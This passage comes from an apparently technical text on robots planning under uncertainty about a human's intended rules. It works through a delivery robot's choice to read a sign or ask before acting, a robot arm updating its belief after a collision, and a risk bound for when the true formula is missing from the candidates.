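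A planner can handle evidence about the human's intention in the same way. The true formula becomes a hidden part of the state that never changes but affects what the agent observes, such as a notice on a wall or an objection from a passer-by. The result is a partially observable MDP, in which the agent can't see the whole state and acts on a belief about the hidden part. The planner has to prepare for every belief that the evidence might produce, which is usually too much to compute exactly. The Bayes-adaptive method approximates the solution by simulating possible futures, stopping each one once the agent can no longer satisfy the formula. With several candidate formulas, a simulation would have to continue until the outcome of every one was decided.

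Hatanaka and colleagues study a related problem in which the instruction is certain but the robot doesn't know for sure which steps it has completed. Their agent learns both how to move and when to consult its unreliable event detector. More readings are not always better, because the belief update treats each one as a new chance that the event has happened. Suppose the robot must visit a, and at some other place the detector wrongly gives a 20 percent probability that the robot is at a. After ten readings there, the robot's belief that it has visited a is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. An agent inferring human intentions could make the same mistake if it counted ten glances at one ambiguous notice as ten separate pieces of evidence.

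### A sign at the corridor entrance

If we ignore the scan, the delivery robot only needs to know whether the corridor is off limits. The probability that it is off limits is 0.45. The robot can find out by reading a sign at the entrance, without going in. If the sign forbids entry, the robot has to turn back and take the long way round. It has lost time by then, so it delivers on time with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8.

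| Plan | Success if the corridor is allowed | Success if it is off limits | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, ignoring the sign | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Long route from the start | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Read the sign, then choose | 1 | 0.7 | 0.865 |
| Ask before leaving, then choose | 1 | 0.8 | 0.91 |

Reading the sign gives 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.865, which is 0.065 more than taking the long route from the start. Asking before leaving increases that gain to 0.11, because the robot gets the same information before losing any time.

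A planner with a fixed belief would wrongly assume that the robot had to choose without knowing the rule when it reached the entrance. The best option there would then be the detour, with a 0.7 chance of success, so the planner would take the long route from the start.

If q is the probability that the corridor is off limits, reading the sign succeeds with probability 1 − 0.3q, which is better than the long route if q is below two thirds. At q = 0.45, reading the sign is worthwhile if the detour afterward succeeds more than about 56 percent of the time.

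The sign doesn't have to be perfectly reliable. Suppose it is wrong with probability e, whether or not the corridor is allowed. If the corridor is allowed, the robot succeeds with probability 1 − 0.3e, because a wrong sign sends it on an unnecessary detour. If the corridor is off limits, the robot succeeds with probability 0.7(1 − e), because a wrong sign sends it in. The overall probability of success is 0.865 − 0.48e, which is above 0.8 when e is below about 0.135. If entering a forbidden corridor is worse than being late, the robot would need a more reliable sign.

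### Replanning after a collision

Chou and colleagues' experiment, in which a robot arm hit a box that was missing from its model, shows what updating a belief involves in practice, although the belief was about obstacles instead of formulas. Two demonstrations had made it certain that part of the shelf was there but left its full extent uncertain. The program drew 100 possible shelves from its belief, each a single box, and planned a path around the uncertain region.

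When the arm hit the other box, the contact sensor showed only that some part of the arm's end had touched something. The program represented this as a condition that at least one of 300 points on the surface of the arm's end was inside an obstacle. It also recorded the space the arm had already passed through as free.

This kind of update removes every candidate that contradicts the evidence and rescales the probabilities of the others to add up to 1. Here it removed every candidate with only one box, so the program allowed for two boxes, which doubled the number of unknown dimensions from 6 to 12. The program then worked out which pairs of boxes fitted all the evidence, drew 100 new samples and planned a path farther from the shelf, which reached the goal.

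The arm's joints moved 8.19 radians in total. A planner without the demonstrations or the assumption about boxes needed 18.24 radians, because the arm had to bump into the shelf several times to locate it. A planner that assumed every untried path was free needed 143.31. These totals come from one task, so they show that the approach can work but not how often.

The update was also slow. Chou and colleagues report that incorporating a contact measurement with 300 points takes 30 minutes, because any combination of the points could be inside an obstacle. In their quadrotor experiments, they avoided this wait by preparing back-up plans in advance, but that works only if nothing unexpected appears. A finite list of formulas should be much faster to update after a clear verdict on a run, because the program only has to check which formulas agree with the verdict.

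### When the true formula is missing

The gap in the arm's belief became apparent only when the arm hit something. Its risk estimate did not reflect the gap, because the probabilities of the listed candidates always add up to 1. Some update rules hide the gap even after the evidence arrives. If a learner gives every candidate the same tiny likelihood instead of zero, that likelihood cancels out when the learner rescales the probabilities, which leaves the belief unchanged. The learner should therefore check how well its best candidate explains the evidence before rescaling.

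The clearest test of the delivery robot's three candidates is whether the human objects to a run that satisfies all of them. If the robot takes the long route, scans the parcel and delivers on time, and the human still objects, none of the candidates can be the true formula. Perhaps the robot should have knocked first. If the human is satisfied, the robot hasn't learned which of the three is true.

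The risk can be bounded if the designer has some idea of how often the true formula is missing. Let u be the probability that it is, and let r be the probability of a violation that the planner calculates from its belief. The worst possibility is that the plan always violates a missing formula, so:

probability of a violation ≤ (1 − u)r + u

The calculated risks of breaking a true prohibition were 0.12 for the long route and 0 for the long route with scan. If u is 0.05, the bounds are 0.164 and 0.05. A designer with a limit of 0.12 could have accepted the long route before, but can no longer be sure that it meets the limit. If u is larger than the limit, no plan can be shown to meet the limit, however cautious the plan is about the listed candidates.

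This bound is often pessimistic, because a missing formula may share most of its rules with the candidates on the list. But u can't be calculated from the belief, so the designer has to test the learner on tasks with known formulas and count how often the true one is missing. Even if the true formula were on the list in all 60 test tasks, u could still be as high as about 5 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

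Such tests are informative only about similar tasks. A designer who relied on the 99 percent target of Sundarsingh and colleagues would set u at 0.01, but 15.5 percent of the translations failed on unfamiliar instructions. A plan with a calculated risk of zero could have violated the human's intention up to 15.5 percent of the time. If the robot can ask questions, it should therefore include "none of these" among the possible answers, so that the human can report a missing formula before the robot acts.
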